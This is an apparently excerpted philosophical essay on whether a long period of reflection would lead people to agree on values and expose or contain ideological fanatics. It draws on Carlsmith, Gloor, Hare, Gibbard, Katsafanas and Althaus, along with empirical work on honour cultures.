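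People who are not classical utilitarians face further questions of the same kind. They have to decide exactly which theory of welfare is right, whether anything matters apart from welfare, and how to weigh one good against another. Even the mathematical form of a theory can affect which choice is better. Suppose a civilisation can have a million flourishing worlds for certain, or take an even chance of three million worlds or none. If value is proportional to the number of worlds, the gamble is better, because it is worth 1.5 million worlds on average. If value grows with the square root of the number, the certain option is better, because it is worth 1,000 and the gamble is worth about 866 on average. Two people who agree about everything that happens on these worlds could therefore still disagree about whether to gamble.

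Small chances of disagreement also add up. If a near-best future depends on 20 such questions, and two careful people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time. This assumes the questions are independent, which is too pessimistic, since people who agree about welfare are probably more likely to agree about population. If only two or three of the questions matter much, the chance of agreeing on those is far higher.

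People who start with the same values may still end up with different ones, because they may make different choices about how to reflect. A person whose preferences conflict has to decide which of them to give up, or whether she minds the conflict. She also has to decide how much weight to give her intuitions against the simplicity of a theory, which arguments should persuade her, and how far from her present values she is willing to end up.

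### Why there is no neutral way to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, has asked whether anyone could choose a procedure for reflection without already relying on the values it is supposed to produce. He had been inclined towards the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some suitable idealisation. This works well for simple mistakes, which the idealised self can correct just by knowing a fact. A man who dotes on a puppy that is really a robot with no feelings would stop caring about its happiness if he knew what it was. But a woman who prefers visiting New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York has a different problem, because no fact about the cities determines which preference she should drop.

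In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel with no false statements or bad logic reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealised self has read everything, it has read this novel and is an egoist. She would call that change brainwashing now, but insight after reading the novel. A moral realist can say that one of these verdicts is correct. If there are no moral facts, only her own choice seems able to decide between them.

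Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure for reflection. The first is to look for a neutral standard, and full information seems the best candidate. But full information does not settle conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake, and she may reach different conclusions if she learns the same facts in a different order. The second is to use whatever procedure she now favours. But she may be torn about that too, and some people favour procedures that would stop them from learning much, such as fixing their beliefs early and never reconsidering them. The third is to use the procedure she would favour if she were idealised, which is circular. It also rules out very little, since thorough enough brainwashing would convince its victim that brainwashing was the right way to find the truth.

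Lukas Gloor, who defends moral anti-realism in a series of essays, comes to a similar view by imagining the process in detail. He separates the reflection environment, which is everything a person has to help her think, from her reflection strategy, which is how she uses it. The environment might be a quiet house by a lake with a superintelligent adviser, virtual-reality experiments and copies of herself who have lived different lives. She might use a conservative strategy, protecting certain convictions and reflecting only on the rest, or an open-minded one, learning as much as possible before she commits to anything.

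Gloor does not think either strategy is best for everyone. An open-minded person has to start forming convictions at some point or she will never reach an answer. If realism is true, she should do so once she can see which answer is correct. If it is false, no moment is obviously right, and the one she chooses may affect what she ends up believing.

She also has to make many practical decisions before and during her reflection. If she spends years alone, loneliness might distort her judgement, but if she brings in friends, she may drift towards their values. Enhancing her own mind might help her to understand more, or it might turn her into someone whose judgement she has no reason to trust. Even a comfortable setting could influence her. Some people become altruists because they see terrible things happening and feel that they have to help, but nobody needs help in a house by a lake with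 the outside world on pause. A person who reflected there might come to care more about designing a perfect future and less about preventing disasters. Gloor argues that someone has to choose the setting and that the choice is partly a moral one, without claiming that such a change in values would be an error.

If a person could go through a long period of reflection several times, meeting the arguments in a different order each time, she might end up with different values. Gloor would then call her values under-defined, meaning that all the facts about her psychology and beliefs do not determine a single set of values as hers. If one person would not reliably reach the same values each time, there is little reason to expect her to agree with billions of others who started from different views. Nobody has run such an experiment on anything like the required scale, so how far people's values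 are under-defined remains unknown.

### Refusing the answer

Even if all these difficulties were solved and everyone's idealised self wanted the same thing, the people themselves might still disagree, because some would decline to follow their idealised self's recommendation.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something he has no concept for. The closest short answer is that what they compute isn't conscious. The other Carlsmith tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The real Carlsmith can see what is good about happy puppies, but he can't tell whether the other has understood something precious or gone wrong.

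A realist has a strong reason to trust his idealised self, since he can treat it as an expert and would agree with it if he knew what it knows. For a subjectivist, the fact that he would come to want what his idealised self wants under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. Carlsmith thinks he may refuse to follow it. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to reject that self and the procedure that produced it. On this view, idealised selves are advisers, sometimes very good ones, and people partly create their values by choosing which of them to listen to.

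Even if a long reflection established beyond doubt what everyone would want after a million years of thought, people would divide into those who accept the result and those who prefer what they want now. This makes convergence harder to achieve than most discussions of idealised values suggest.

### What would draw people together

The earlier picture of two walkers can make the dispute more precise, although it is only an illustration, not a model of how anybody thinks. Each pair of one-metre steps adds 2 square metres to the average squared distance between them. If both walkers move a tenth of the way towards a shared landmark before each step, they remove 19% of that squared distance, so the gap stops growing at a little over 3 metres, where the gain and the loss are equal. If they move only a hundredth of the way, the gap still eventually stops growing, typically at about 10 metres.

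A realist can expect people to converge even if moral truth pulls on them only weakly, provided that it pulls on everyone and they have enough time. A subjectivist may agree that reflection pulls each person somewhere, but thinks it pulls them towards their own idealised values. On this view, if those values differ, more reflection will not remove the disagreement, just as two people walking to landmarks 100 metres apart will end up about 100 metres apart however long they walk.

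People also influence one another. Suppose there is no landmark, but before each step both walkers move towards each other by a tenth of the gap between them. They will then stay within about 2.4 metres of each other, which looks like convergence. But their midpoint wanders freely and is typically about 71 metres from the start after 10,000 steps, so they could have ended up together almost anywhere. In the same way, people in a single worldwide conversation lasting thousands of years might come to agree on almost anything, and they would find it hard to tell whether they were approaching a truth or only moving closer to each other.

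Advanced technology would probably let people's values drift further apart as they reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some people would stay roughly as they are, while others would enhance their bodies, or upload their minds and rewrite them in many different ways. People might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. Today, everyone who reflects has a human body and a human lifespan, and both probably limit how far their values can diverge.

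### A disagreement about insults

Some philosophers have looked for actual disagreements that seem likely to survive reflection. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Richard Brandt went to live among the Hopi of the American Southwest to look for one, because anthropologists of his day seldom recorded whether a moral disagreement came from a disagreement about facts. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that they soon died, and according to one informant nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this. The Hopi he spoke to did not think that animals felt no pain or would be rewarded in an afterlife, and they seemed to regard animals as closer to humans than most white Americans did. He cautiously concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference of attitude.

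In *As a Matter of Fact*, the philosophers John Doris and Stephen Stich make a similar case using the psychologists Nisbett and Cohen's work on the culture of honour in the American South, an argument Doris later developed with Alexandra Plakias. Nisbett and Cohen had found that white men in the South were more likely than those elsewhere to be involved in killings that arose from arguments, but not in killings during robberies and other felonies. White southerners were also more likely than northerners to say that violence would be "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. These patterns suggest a particular attitude to insults rather than a general taste for violence.

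In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent letters to hundreds of employers across the United States from a fictional job applicant, a hard-working man of 27 with one conviction. In one version, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the other, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, laughed at him and challenged him to step outside. The researchers scored 112 replies. Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic and helpful than northern ones to the applicant who had killed, but the two groups did not differ in their replies to the one who had stolen. One southern employer wrote that anyone could have been in that situation and invited the applicant to drop in.

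*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), by Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments on white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. In the one that Doris and Stich describe, each man gave a saliva sample, supposedly to measure his blood sugar, and then walked down a narrow corridor where an actor bumped into him and called him an asshole. Second samples taken a few minutes later showed large rises among the southerners in testosterone and in cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. The northerners' levels changed much less.

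Doris and Stich then consider whether ideal conditions would remove the disagreement. Southerners need not be partial, since they can apply the code to everyone, and the southern employers extended it to a stranger from Michigan. Both sides can agree that the man in the bar insulted the applicant. Nobody has shown that southerners reason worse than northerners. If a southerner learned how many deaths the code causes, he might give it up, or he might say that honour is worth those deaths. Doris and Stich think that a realist who expects him to change his mind has to supply evidence.

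They call their conclusion tentative, and the experiments support it less directly than they might appear to. Nisbett and Cohen measured reactions such as hormone levels, not moral judgements, and a man can feel angry while believing he ought to walk away. The letters come closer to measuring judgement, but the employers may also have disagreed about the factual question of whether someone who once killed in a bar fight is likely to be dangerous at work. Neither study had participants reflect on honour at length, let alone under ideal conditions. The evidence shows that moral attitudes can differ between people who share a country and a language, long after the herding economy that may have produced the difference has gone, but it is an inference that they would still differ after reflection.

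Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019) describe honour as an important perspective for explaining differences between cultures. Nisbett and Cohen's explanation of the honour code, that it began as a way to deter cattle thieves, is more contested. Dan Demetriou's *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to it and argues that honour is a system of norms for competing over prestige. If Demetriou is right, a man who abandons the code because he keeps no cattle has relied on a mistaken account of its origin.

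Demetriou accepts that his theory helps Doris and Plakias in one way, because it implies that honour cultures differ more deeply from liberal ones. But he takes the lasting appeal of honour, and its plausibility in some settings, as a sign that there is more than one set of sound moral principles. That would defend realism against their argument, but it gives little reason to hope that everyone will come to share one view.

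Other realists still expect agreement. Robson (2022) examines another case that anti-realists use, in which a magistrate can pacify a mob by punishing an innocent person. He argues that people's answers reflect defects, such as partiality, that ideal judges would not have. He adds that individuals and groups develop morally at different rates and rely on different moral models, so one should expect cross-cultural disagreement now even if ideal judges would agree. Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, appeals to how people acquire moral norms and make everyday judgements. This fits the earlier reply that few people on either side have examined their views about honour.

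These replies are reasonable, but they make the expectation of agreement hard to test, because any actual disagreement can count as a sign that somebody has not yet reflected well enough. Enoch instead argues that disagreement about what is right or good does not undermine realism about it. That may be enough to defend the existence of moral truths, but a long reflection succeeds only if people also find them.

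### How much agreement would be enough

Optimists can answer that MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard for agreement. Their argument about free parameters shows at most that people would not agree exactly. Carlsmith, despite his doubts, thinks that hardly any plausible version of his idealised self would want to torture cats or spend its resources eating bricks. These versions may disagree about what is best but agree that a great many things are worthless or terrible. That much agreement would be valuable, since the purpose of the period is to prevent irreversible mistakes. It would still leave out anyone with sufficiently unusual values, such as the perfectly consistent Caligula whom philosophers imagine, who wants above all to make others suffer.

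Another reply is that reflection may draw people toward the same views after all. Perhaps the arguments for the correct view are much better than the arguments for its rivals. Or perhaps goodness is a property of experiences that people notice by having them, so anyone who had the best experiences would tend to believe they were good. If so, even two selfish people exploring what they enjoy might end up with similar values. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the idea has some merit but advise against being at all confident in it. They add that the best experiences may be ones no human could have, much as a bat cannot grasp what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

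Some values might also spread without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. If a group began with 1% of all wealth and its holdings grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, it would own about 59% after 500 years. A long reflection would allow time for this. But the winners would need only patience, and they might have saved for a misguided ideology or for their own very long lives. If they came to own nearly everything, society would agree about values without having learned anything about them.

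MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in partial convergence, in which a minority reaches the right view and wants to act on it. They would count a minority with as little as a millionth of all power, which would be 10,000 people if 10 billion people held power equally. How much so few people could achieve depends on what they could get by bargaining with everyone else. MacAskill once estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. After considering arguments of this kind, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5 to 10%.

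They also think people should act as if broad convergence were possible, even if it is not the most likely case. They distinguish worlds where almost nobody's values would converge, worlds where humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, and worlds where a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge. They find the second case less plausible than most people do, because shared human preferences seem too weak to determine so many free parameters.

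Without convergence, a person who cared only about her own idealised values would do best to seek power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose she starts with a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold. By her values, this raises the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything, a gain of about a millionth. With broad convergence, they suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value. She could match the gain from seeking power by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, and they think someone who devoted her life to it could do better.

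The calculation gives a reason to act as though people would converge, not a reason to believe that they would. Gloor also thinks that such a wager has force only for some people. A person who is undecided about what to value loses little by keeping an open mind, and she might discover that there is an answer. A person who has firm moral convictions and doubts that there is a moral truth to find has less reason to reflect, because she could lose something she cares about deeply if she let an unpredictable process replace those convictions.

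## The case that reflection would expose fanatical values

A long reflection could show that some values are fanatical even if it didn't lead people to agree on the best future. For example, two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences should fill a galaxy can easily agree that nobody should fill it with death camps.

There are three main reasons to expect reflection to expose fanatics. Fanatical creeds often rest on false claims, which better knowledge would correct. Few of their followers would accept being treated the way they want their enemies treated. And fanatics tend to reject criticism, which should make them easy to spot in a society that spends centuries asking everyone to justify their views.

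### Creeds with false premises

Many terrible moral views have combined fairly ordinary values with false beliefs. Nazi propaganda told Germans that Jews had caused the defeat of 1918 and were conspiring to rule the world. Someone who believed this could start from the widely accepted principle that a nation may defend itself and conclude that Jews should be killed. Without those false beliefs, the principle gives no support to killing them. Similarly, people who obey a command only because they think God gave it lose their reason to obey if they learn that he did not.

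Catholicism is not a fanatical creed in the sense used here, but it shows how the argument works and where a believer would resist it. Some people who write about idealised values argue that Catholicism would not survive reflection, because it is false and a believer has to avoid certain simple, true thoughts to go on believing it. A Catholic and a hedonistic utilitarian want very different worlds, but on this view their idealised selves might not, because the Catholic's idealised self would no longer be Catholic. (The utilitarian's might have given up utilitarianism too.)

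A Catholic can reply that God exists and Christ rose from the dead, so anyone who knew all the facts would know these too, and the sceptic's view would not survive reflection. The sceptic infers that Catholicism is unstable from the premise that it is false, so the argument cannot persuade anyone who rejects that premise. The Catholic may add that people learn some truths through faith, and that a procedure which admits only public evidence excludes those truths from the start.

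Both of them can still agree that a creed should be abandoned if its factual premises are false. This agreement is most useful when people on every side can investigate the premises. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, for example, purports to record Jewish plans for world domination. In 1921 *The Times* of London showed that the *Protocols* had copied much of its text from an old satire on Napoleon III, and anyone could compare the two. The existence of God is much harder to investigate, and 10,000 years of inquiry might leave careful people divided about it.

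Even a decisive refutation may not move a committed believer. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler treated a newspaper's complaints that the *Protocols* were a forgery as the best proof that they were genuine. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, the philosopher Katsafanas (2019) retells a more extreme case from an 1880 Boston medical journal. Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in Massachusetts, believed that God had ordered him to kill his daughter. He killed her and persuaded about twenty fellow Adventists that she would rise on the third day. When she did not, he was untroubled, reasoning that "day" in scripture could mean a period of unknown length.

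Freeman protected his belief by changing the prediction after it failed. Anyone who had written down the original could see what he had done, so the failure could expose his creed to other people even if he didn't see it himself. The journal presented its cases as examples of insanity as well as fanaticism, so ordinary members of a political movement may be unlike Freeman. But it would still be sensible to keep public records of what each creed predicts during a long reflection, whether or not the believers paid attention.

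Correcting someone's factual beliefs also does not change values that no longer depend on those beliefs. A man may come to hate a neighbouring people because he falsely believes they committed crimes, then learn the truth and still hate them. If he then says only that he wants a world without them, he has made no factual claim that anyone could refute.

### Changing places

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare proposed an argument that could reach such a man. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he held that moral judgements have two logical features. They are universalisable, meaning that judging one case commits the speaker to the same judgement about every case exactly like it, whoever is in which position. They are also prescriptive, meaning that a person who sincerely says something ought to happen is calling for it to happen. So a creditor who says he ought to send his debtor to prison must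 accept that his own creditor ought to send him to prison in the same circumstances. If he cannot accept that, he must withdraw the judgement about his debtor.

Hare imagined showing a Nazi convincing evidence that the Nazi's parents were Jews. The Nazi has said that Jews ought to die, so he must now either agree that he ought to die too or give up the judgement. He faces the same choice even if he is then told that the evidence was a trick, because his judgement also covers the hypothetical case in which he is Jewish. Hare expected almost every Nazi to give way. But a man who cared more about a world without Jews than about his own life could consistently ask to be sent to the camps. Hare called this man a fanatic and conceded that the argument could not refute him.

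He took some comfort in thinking that such people are rare, and that fanatical movements depend on many more supporters who have never properly imagined what their victims suffer. This is a good reason for optimism about a long reflection. If a movement had 10 million members and only one in a hundred would accept his own death under its rules, reflection might reduce it to 100,000. That is still enough to do great harm, but far fewer than a movement needs to win an election.

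In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to answer the fanatic as well. He argued that I cannot fully know what another person wants, and how strongly, without coming to want the same, just as strongly, for myself if I were in his position. A Nazi who fully understood his victims would therefore acquire, for each of them, a preference not to be killed if he were in that person's place. He would have to weigh these preferences against his ideal as he would weigh his own conflicting wishes, and could make a moral judgement only in favour of the stronger side.

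Suppose one fanatic wants 100 people dead with a strength of 10, and each of them wants to live with a strength of 5. Once he has taken on all their preferences, he has 10 units in favour of the killing and 100 × 5 = 500 against. The killing would be justified only if he wanted it more than fifty times as strongly. Hare accepted that his theory would justify the killing if a fanatic's desire were that strong, but he doubted that anyone like that exists.

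But with 51 fanatics, the preferences for the killing total 510 and the victims lose. More realistically, people want to live far more strongly than their enemies want them dead. If each victim's preference has a strength of 1,000, it would take 10,001 fanatics to outweigh the 100 victims, but a small minority may live among millions who hate it. Hare could reply that much of this hatred rests on false beliefs and would shrink once people knew the truth. The economist John Harsanyi, another utilitarian, would leave sadistic and other antisocial preferences out of the sum. That protects the minority, but it requires a prior moral judgement that such preferences should not count, which the fanatic rejects.

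Many philosophers also doubt that understanding a preference means acquiring it. A sober man may know exactly how badly he would want another drink if he were drunk, and still want his friends to refuse him. Similarly, a Nazi might know exactly how much he would want to live if he were Jewish, and still want someone to kill him in that case. Hare also conceded that a person could escape the argument by making no moral judgements.

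Another difficulty is that these arguments favour consistency, and some fanatics are very consistent. Chouraqui (2019), in *Fanaticism as a Worldview*, defines fanaticism as the outlook of someone who assumes that nobody can be both consistent and moderate. Such a person sees compromise as hypocrisy or weakness of will. Hare's Nazi, who would send his own family to the camps, fits this definition well. A Nazi who spared a Jewish neighbour out of pity would be morally better despite being less consistent.

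A search for contradictions may also find fewer than expected. Chouraqui (2022), in *Fanaticism and Liberalism*, gives the example of a religious man who opposes abortion but thinks that gay people should be stoned to death. If he holds both views because he thinks scripture commands them, he is consistent in following scripture, however badly he reads it, even though he seems to contradict himself about the value of life. Chouraqui may connect fanaticism too closely with principle, since he calls Kant's categorical imperative the archetypal philosophical statement of fanaticism. But he is right that a person can correct every inconsistency in a terrible view without making it less terrible.

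### The ideally coherent Caligula

An extreme example of this possibility is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent" Caligula, mentioned earlier and named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. He wants only to make others suffer, but he has no false beliefs about non-moral facts, makes no errors of logic and understands exactly how torture feels to his victims. If reflection can correct only failings of these kinds, he could reflect for 10,000 years and still want to torture people.

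He can also escape both of Hare's arguments. If he is willing to let others torture him, he can accept trading places with his victims. When Hare asks him to weigh his victims' preferences, he can answer that he never claimed that anyone *ought* to be tortured and only intends to torture them. He may belong to no sacred group and think nobody evil, in which case he is not a fanatic in the sense used here, and a society could expose every fanatic without reforming him.

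Moral realists can say that Caligula is mistaken about what is valuable. Parfit made a similar claim about an imaginary man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about what the pain will be like, but Parfit still thought his preference irrational. A realist who argues this way has to assume that there are truths about what we have reason to want, regardless of what we actually want. To hope that reflection would change Caligula, she must also assume that he could recognize these truths and that they would move him. Nothing in Gibbard's description suggests that they would move him.

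Kantians deny that Caligula is coherent. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats his own aims as worth pursuing already values his humanity, meaning his capacity to choose aims for reasons. She also argues that reasons are public, so he must value the same capacity in everyone else. If she is right, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he tortures somebody, and enough reflection would reveal the contradiction. But the argument depends on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's, and Gibbard, who introduced his Caligula while discussing Korsgaard's work, doubted that consistency alone requires it. Caligula seems able to value his own capacity to choose and still enjoy destroying other people's.

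Sharon Street thinks a person's reasons depend on what he values, so she accepts that an imaginary, fully coherent Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people. She says this seems less shocking once we imagine him in detail, because he would have to be very unlike any human being we know. An actual torturer usually also wants, for example, to be loved by his family or to believe he is acting justly, and thinking about how these desires conflict with torture can give him a reason to stop. This is reassuring if everyone who takes part in the reflection has roughly human motives, but less so if people can rewrite their own minds, as some might during a very long reflection.

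On Street's view, everyone else still has excellent reasons to stop Caligula, and they can stop him without first proving that he has made a mistake. But they have to find out what he wants. An honest Caligula would be easy to recognise, because he would say he wanted to torture people, but a perfectly rational one would see that saying so might get him locked up.

### Refusing criticism

If some fanatics can defend consistent views, it may help to look at how they hold those views. Katsafanas draws an account of this from the Enlightenment philosophers John Locke, David Hume, the Earl of Shaftesbury and Immanuel Kant. On this account, a fanatic is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, refuses to submit it or the premises behind it to rational criticism, and thinks that something beyond reason authorises it. Locke's fanatics feel the hand of God moving within them and so cannot believe they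 are mistaken. If someone like this spent centuries in open debate, other people would almost certainly notice that there was one subject on which he would never consider being wrong.

Kant distinguished fanaticism from mere enthusiasm, in which a passion goes beyond its proper bounds. Katsafanas's example of enthusiasm is a football fan who riots after a match. Once he calms down, he will probably admit that he got carried away, whereas a fanatic will insist that he was right. This suggests that a long reflection would help expose fanatics, because it would give people time to calm down.

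But fanatics do not refuse to reason about everything. Freeman's point about the word "day" was quite clever, since readers of the Bible often do take such terms loosely. Katsafanas also describes a set of questions and answers that Islamic State (ISIS) published about whom its fighters were allowed to enslave. It drew careful conclusions from premises that ISIS members accepted. Anyone who asked these writers for reasons would have received many. The questioner would have to trace the argument back to the premise that the writers refused to discuss, and know enough about the subject to recognise it.

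He would also need a standard for what counts as a refusal, since not doubting that triangles have three sides is perfectly rational. The Enlightenment philosophers objected to the fanatic's grounds for refusing, and each relied on a whole theory of knowledge to explain why private revelation was a bad ground. A believer who rejects that theory will think the test is biased against him, much as the Catholic might object to a procedure that admits only public evidence.

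Katsafanas's main objection is that the account describes many people who are not fanatics. He calls people who meet the three conditions "true believers" and thinks they are common. Pope Francis held to Catholic doctrine all his life and wrote that the revealed truths of faith were not negotiable. On one reading, he met all three conditions, yet he condemned violence and preached toleration. Kant counted Taoist and Buddhist contemplatives among the most extreme fanatics because they sought a loss of self through an insight beyond ordinary reason, but a sage meditating in a dark room does not endanger other people.

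Opponents have also called people fanatics simply for refusing to compromise. Defenders of slavery called abolitionists fanatics, and in 1816 William Wilberforce replied that if feeling for others' suffering was fanaticism, he was "one of the most incurable fanatics ever permitted to be at large". An inquiry that treated every refusal to compromise as a warning sign would have flagged Wilberforce as well as Freeman.

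### Sacred values and threatened groups

Katsafanas separates fanatics from harmless true believers by adding conditions about how a person relates to himself and to others. He begins with sacred values, which psychologists describe as values that people refuse to trade off against anything else. Researchers have also studied these values in the field among people in violent conflicts. On his account, a person treats a sacred value as something he must not compromise or question, and feels emotions such as reverence, dread or hatred about it. A pacifist monk may hold such a value without being a fanatic.

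The fanatic also needs the value to keep a stable sense of self. Katsafanas takes this idea from Nietzsche, who thought that some people would lose theirs without something unconditional to believe in. The fanatic must also think that the value loses its standing if other people reject it. An environmentalist wants more people to protect forests because she needs their help to save the trees, whereas the fanatic thinks that dissent damages the value itself. Katsafanas contrasts the fanatic with the Amish, who have kept their sacred values without much concern about whether the rest of America shares them.

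Finally, the fanatic identifies with a group whose members share the sacred value. He can do this without ever meeting them, since they may live far away or all be dead. These conditions reinforce one another, because anyone who rejects the value seems to threaten both the group and the fanatic's sense of who he is. He becomes inclined to treat outsiders as enemies and suppress them instead of reasoning with them. Katsafanas claims only that this disposes him to violence, since circumstances or other feelings may hold him back. The content of the value also makes some difference, since a person who sincerely holds freedom from coercion sacred can hardly force others to accept it.

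If Katsafanas is right, one could learn more about a possible fanatic by watching how he treats dissent than by asking whether he ever doubts his creed. One test could be to have him live for a generation beside people who openly reject it, which the Amish, and presumably the Pope, would find easy. A long reflection would test this better than a debate, because a fanatic might stay polite for an afternoon but find it harder for thirty years. It is much harder to test what sustains his conviction. Katsafanas admits that it is difficult to tell whether a conviction rests on evidence or on the need for inner unity, just as it may be difficult to tell whether a husband suspects his wife because of what he has seen or because he is jealous.

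The account also implies that followers of a refuted creed may adopt another. Katsafanas mentions a man who was arrested in 2017 for killing his two roommates. He said all three had been neo-Nazis, that he had recently converted to Islam, and that he killed the others because neo-Nazis encourage violence against Muslims. One case is weak evidence for a general theory, but Chouraqui also holds that fanatics change creeds more easily than they become moderate.

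In *Philosophy of Devotion*, Katsafanas (2022) suggests that people often want something to devote themselves to before they have found a particular cause. His examples include three London schoolgirls who left comfortable lives in 2015 to join ISIS and told their families they were searching for religious virtue and meaning. Another is Julia Hill, who lived in a redwood tree for 738 days to stop a company from felling it. Katsafanas calls such examples suggestive, and these people may simply have thought their causes very important. If he is right, though, someone who stops believing in a murderous creed might still devote himself to a harmless cause like Hill's.

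### Whom the tests would catch

The table applies the three tests to four kinds of people.

| Person | Correcting his facts | Asking him to change places | Asking him for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Nazi who believes in a Jewish conspiracy | Removes his main reason, if he accepts the evidence | Stops him, unless he would accept his own death | Exposes him if he refuses to discuss the evidence |
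| A Nazi who would die for a world without Jews | Misses him if his ideal rests on no false claim | Misses him in Hare's 1963 version; in the 1981 version, victims outweigh him only if fanatics are few | Misses him if he is willing to argue |
| The ideally coherent Caligula | Misses him | Misses him if he accepts his own torture and makes no moral claims | Misses him |
| A tolerant believer who will not question his faith | Depends on whether the faith is true | Clears him | Wrongly identifies him as a fanatic |

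Wrongful suspicion could be a serious problem, because tolerant believers probably far outnumber fanatics. Suppose that 100 people in every 10,000 are fanatics, and that asking people for their reasons casts suspicion on 90 of them but also on a fifth of everyone else. Only about 4% of the 2,070 suspects would be fanatics. If the suspects then had to imagine changing places with the people their rule would harm, and this caught 80% of the fanatics among them and 2% of the others, 72 fanatics and about 40 harmless people would remain under suspicion. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. Combining the tests would protect most harmless people, but 28 of the 100 fanatics would escape. Those 28 would probably include the ones who argue best and who, like Hare's Nazi, would accept their own rule if it turned against them.

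## The case that fanatics would resist reflection or capture it

A society that had identified every fanatic would still have to prevent them from ending the reflection or taking it over. The researcher David Althaus raised this problem in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a short note about people whose values might stay bad however long humanity reflected. He was most worried about ideological fanatics and people with malevolent personalities, such as sadists and psychopaths. Both groups may refuse to change and may want others to suffer, whereas merely selfish people are usually indifferent to whether others suffer. Althaus and several co-authors later developed the argument about fanatics in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026).

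The authors attribute to fanatics about 174 million of the 253 million deaths in the largest episodes of mass violence since 1800, though they admit that many of their classifications are debatable. Because this record only shows what fanatics do with power, the authors rely mainly on an account of how fanatics think to predict how they would respond to centuries of argument.

### The fanatical triad

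Althaus and his co-authors describe three marks of ideological fanaticism, which they call the "fanatical triad": certainty, hatred of outsiders and willingness to use any means. Each poses a different problem for a long reflection.

A person who is absolutely certain has no reason to reflect. The most committed fanatics believe they have found an authority that cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a leader or a party. Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess said that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that their organisation could not make mistakes. Someone who believes this would see a long reflection as at best a delay, and at worst something that might lead him or his children into error, so he would rather lock in his values now.

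The paper contrasts this with a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who is not completely certain and could therefore change his mind. Suppose he is 99.9% sure that Jews are conspiring to rule the world, and then finds evidence that is a thousand times more likely if there is no conspiracy than if there is one. By the rules of probability, his confidence should fall to about 50%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should lower it to about 0.1%. If he had started at 100%, no evidence would lower his confidence.

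Hatred of outsiders makes it dangerous for members of a fanatical movement to express doubt. If the movement considers everyone who disagrees evil, it will see a member who starts to disagree as a traitor. Stalin executed Trotskyists, who were also communists, and ISIS murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. Members may also compete to prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures, as they did in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Some Nazis may have begun with fairly mild prejudices, said more extreme things to advance their careers, and gradually come to believe them.

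Fear can also make a movement look more united than it is. Suppose that 60 of its 100 members have doubts, but each will speak only after ten others have spoken. Nobody speaks, and an outsider counts 100 fanatics. A long reflection might change this movement greatly just by protecting the first ten people who speak, but the movement's leaders would have a strong reason to prevent that.

Finally, people who will use any means can attack the process of reflection itself, without having to win an argument or even take part in one. In 1995 Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin because Rabin was willing to give up land that Amir thought God had promised to the Jews.

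### How a minority could take over

After his attempted coup failed in 1923, Hitler said that his party would have to "hold our noses" and enter parliament. In 1928 the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to abolish the existing system, won 13% of the vote between them. By 1933 they had 56%. A long reflection open to everybody could include people who took part only until they were strong enough to end it.

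Althaus and his co-authors note that Hitler's route was unusual, since most fanatics who gained power did so through a coup or a revolution. A longer period of reflection would give fanatics more chances to take over, and they would need to succeed only once. If the chance of a successful takeover were one in 100,000 each year, the chance over 10,000 years would be about 10%. Advanced AI might also let a very small group seize power without a mass movement, monitor everyone for dissent, and extend its leader's life indefinitely.

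The authors still think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world. Dogma leads to bad decisions, such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which caused one of the deadliest famines in history. Fanatics find it hard to keep allies, and talented people tend to leave the countries they rule. The only countries the authors consider clearly governed by fanatics are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. They expect the disadvantages of fanaticism to compound, so a long reflection might gradually weaken fanatical movements if it began before any of them had decisive technology.

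Fanaticism might spread during a long reflection because religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular people. Suppose a fanatical sect starts with 1% of the population and has three children per couple, while everyone else has two. If all the children stay in the sect, it will be a majority after twelve generations, or around 350 years. If a third of them leave in each generation, it will not grow. Much would therefore depend on whether people born into such groups were free to leave, which the most oppressive regimes, such as North Korea, do not allow.

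### What a zealot would want on reflection

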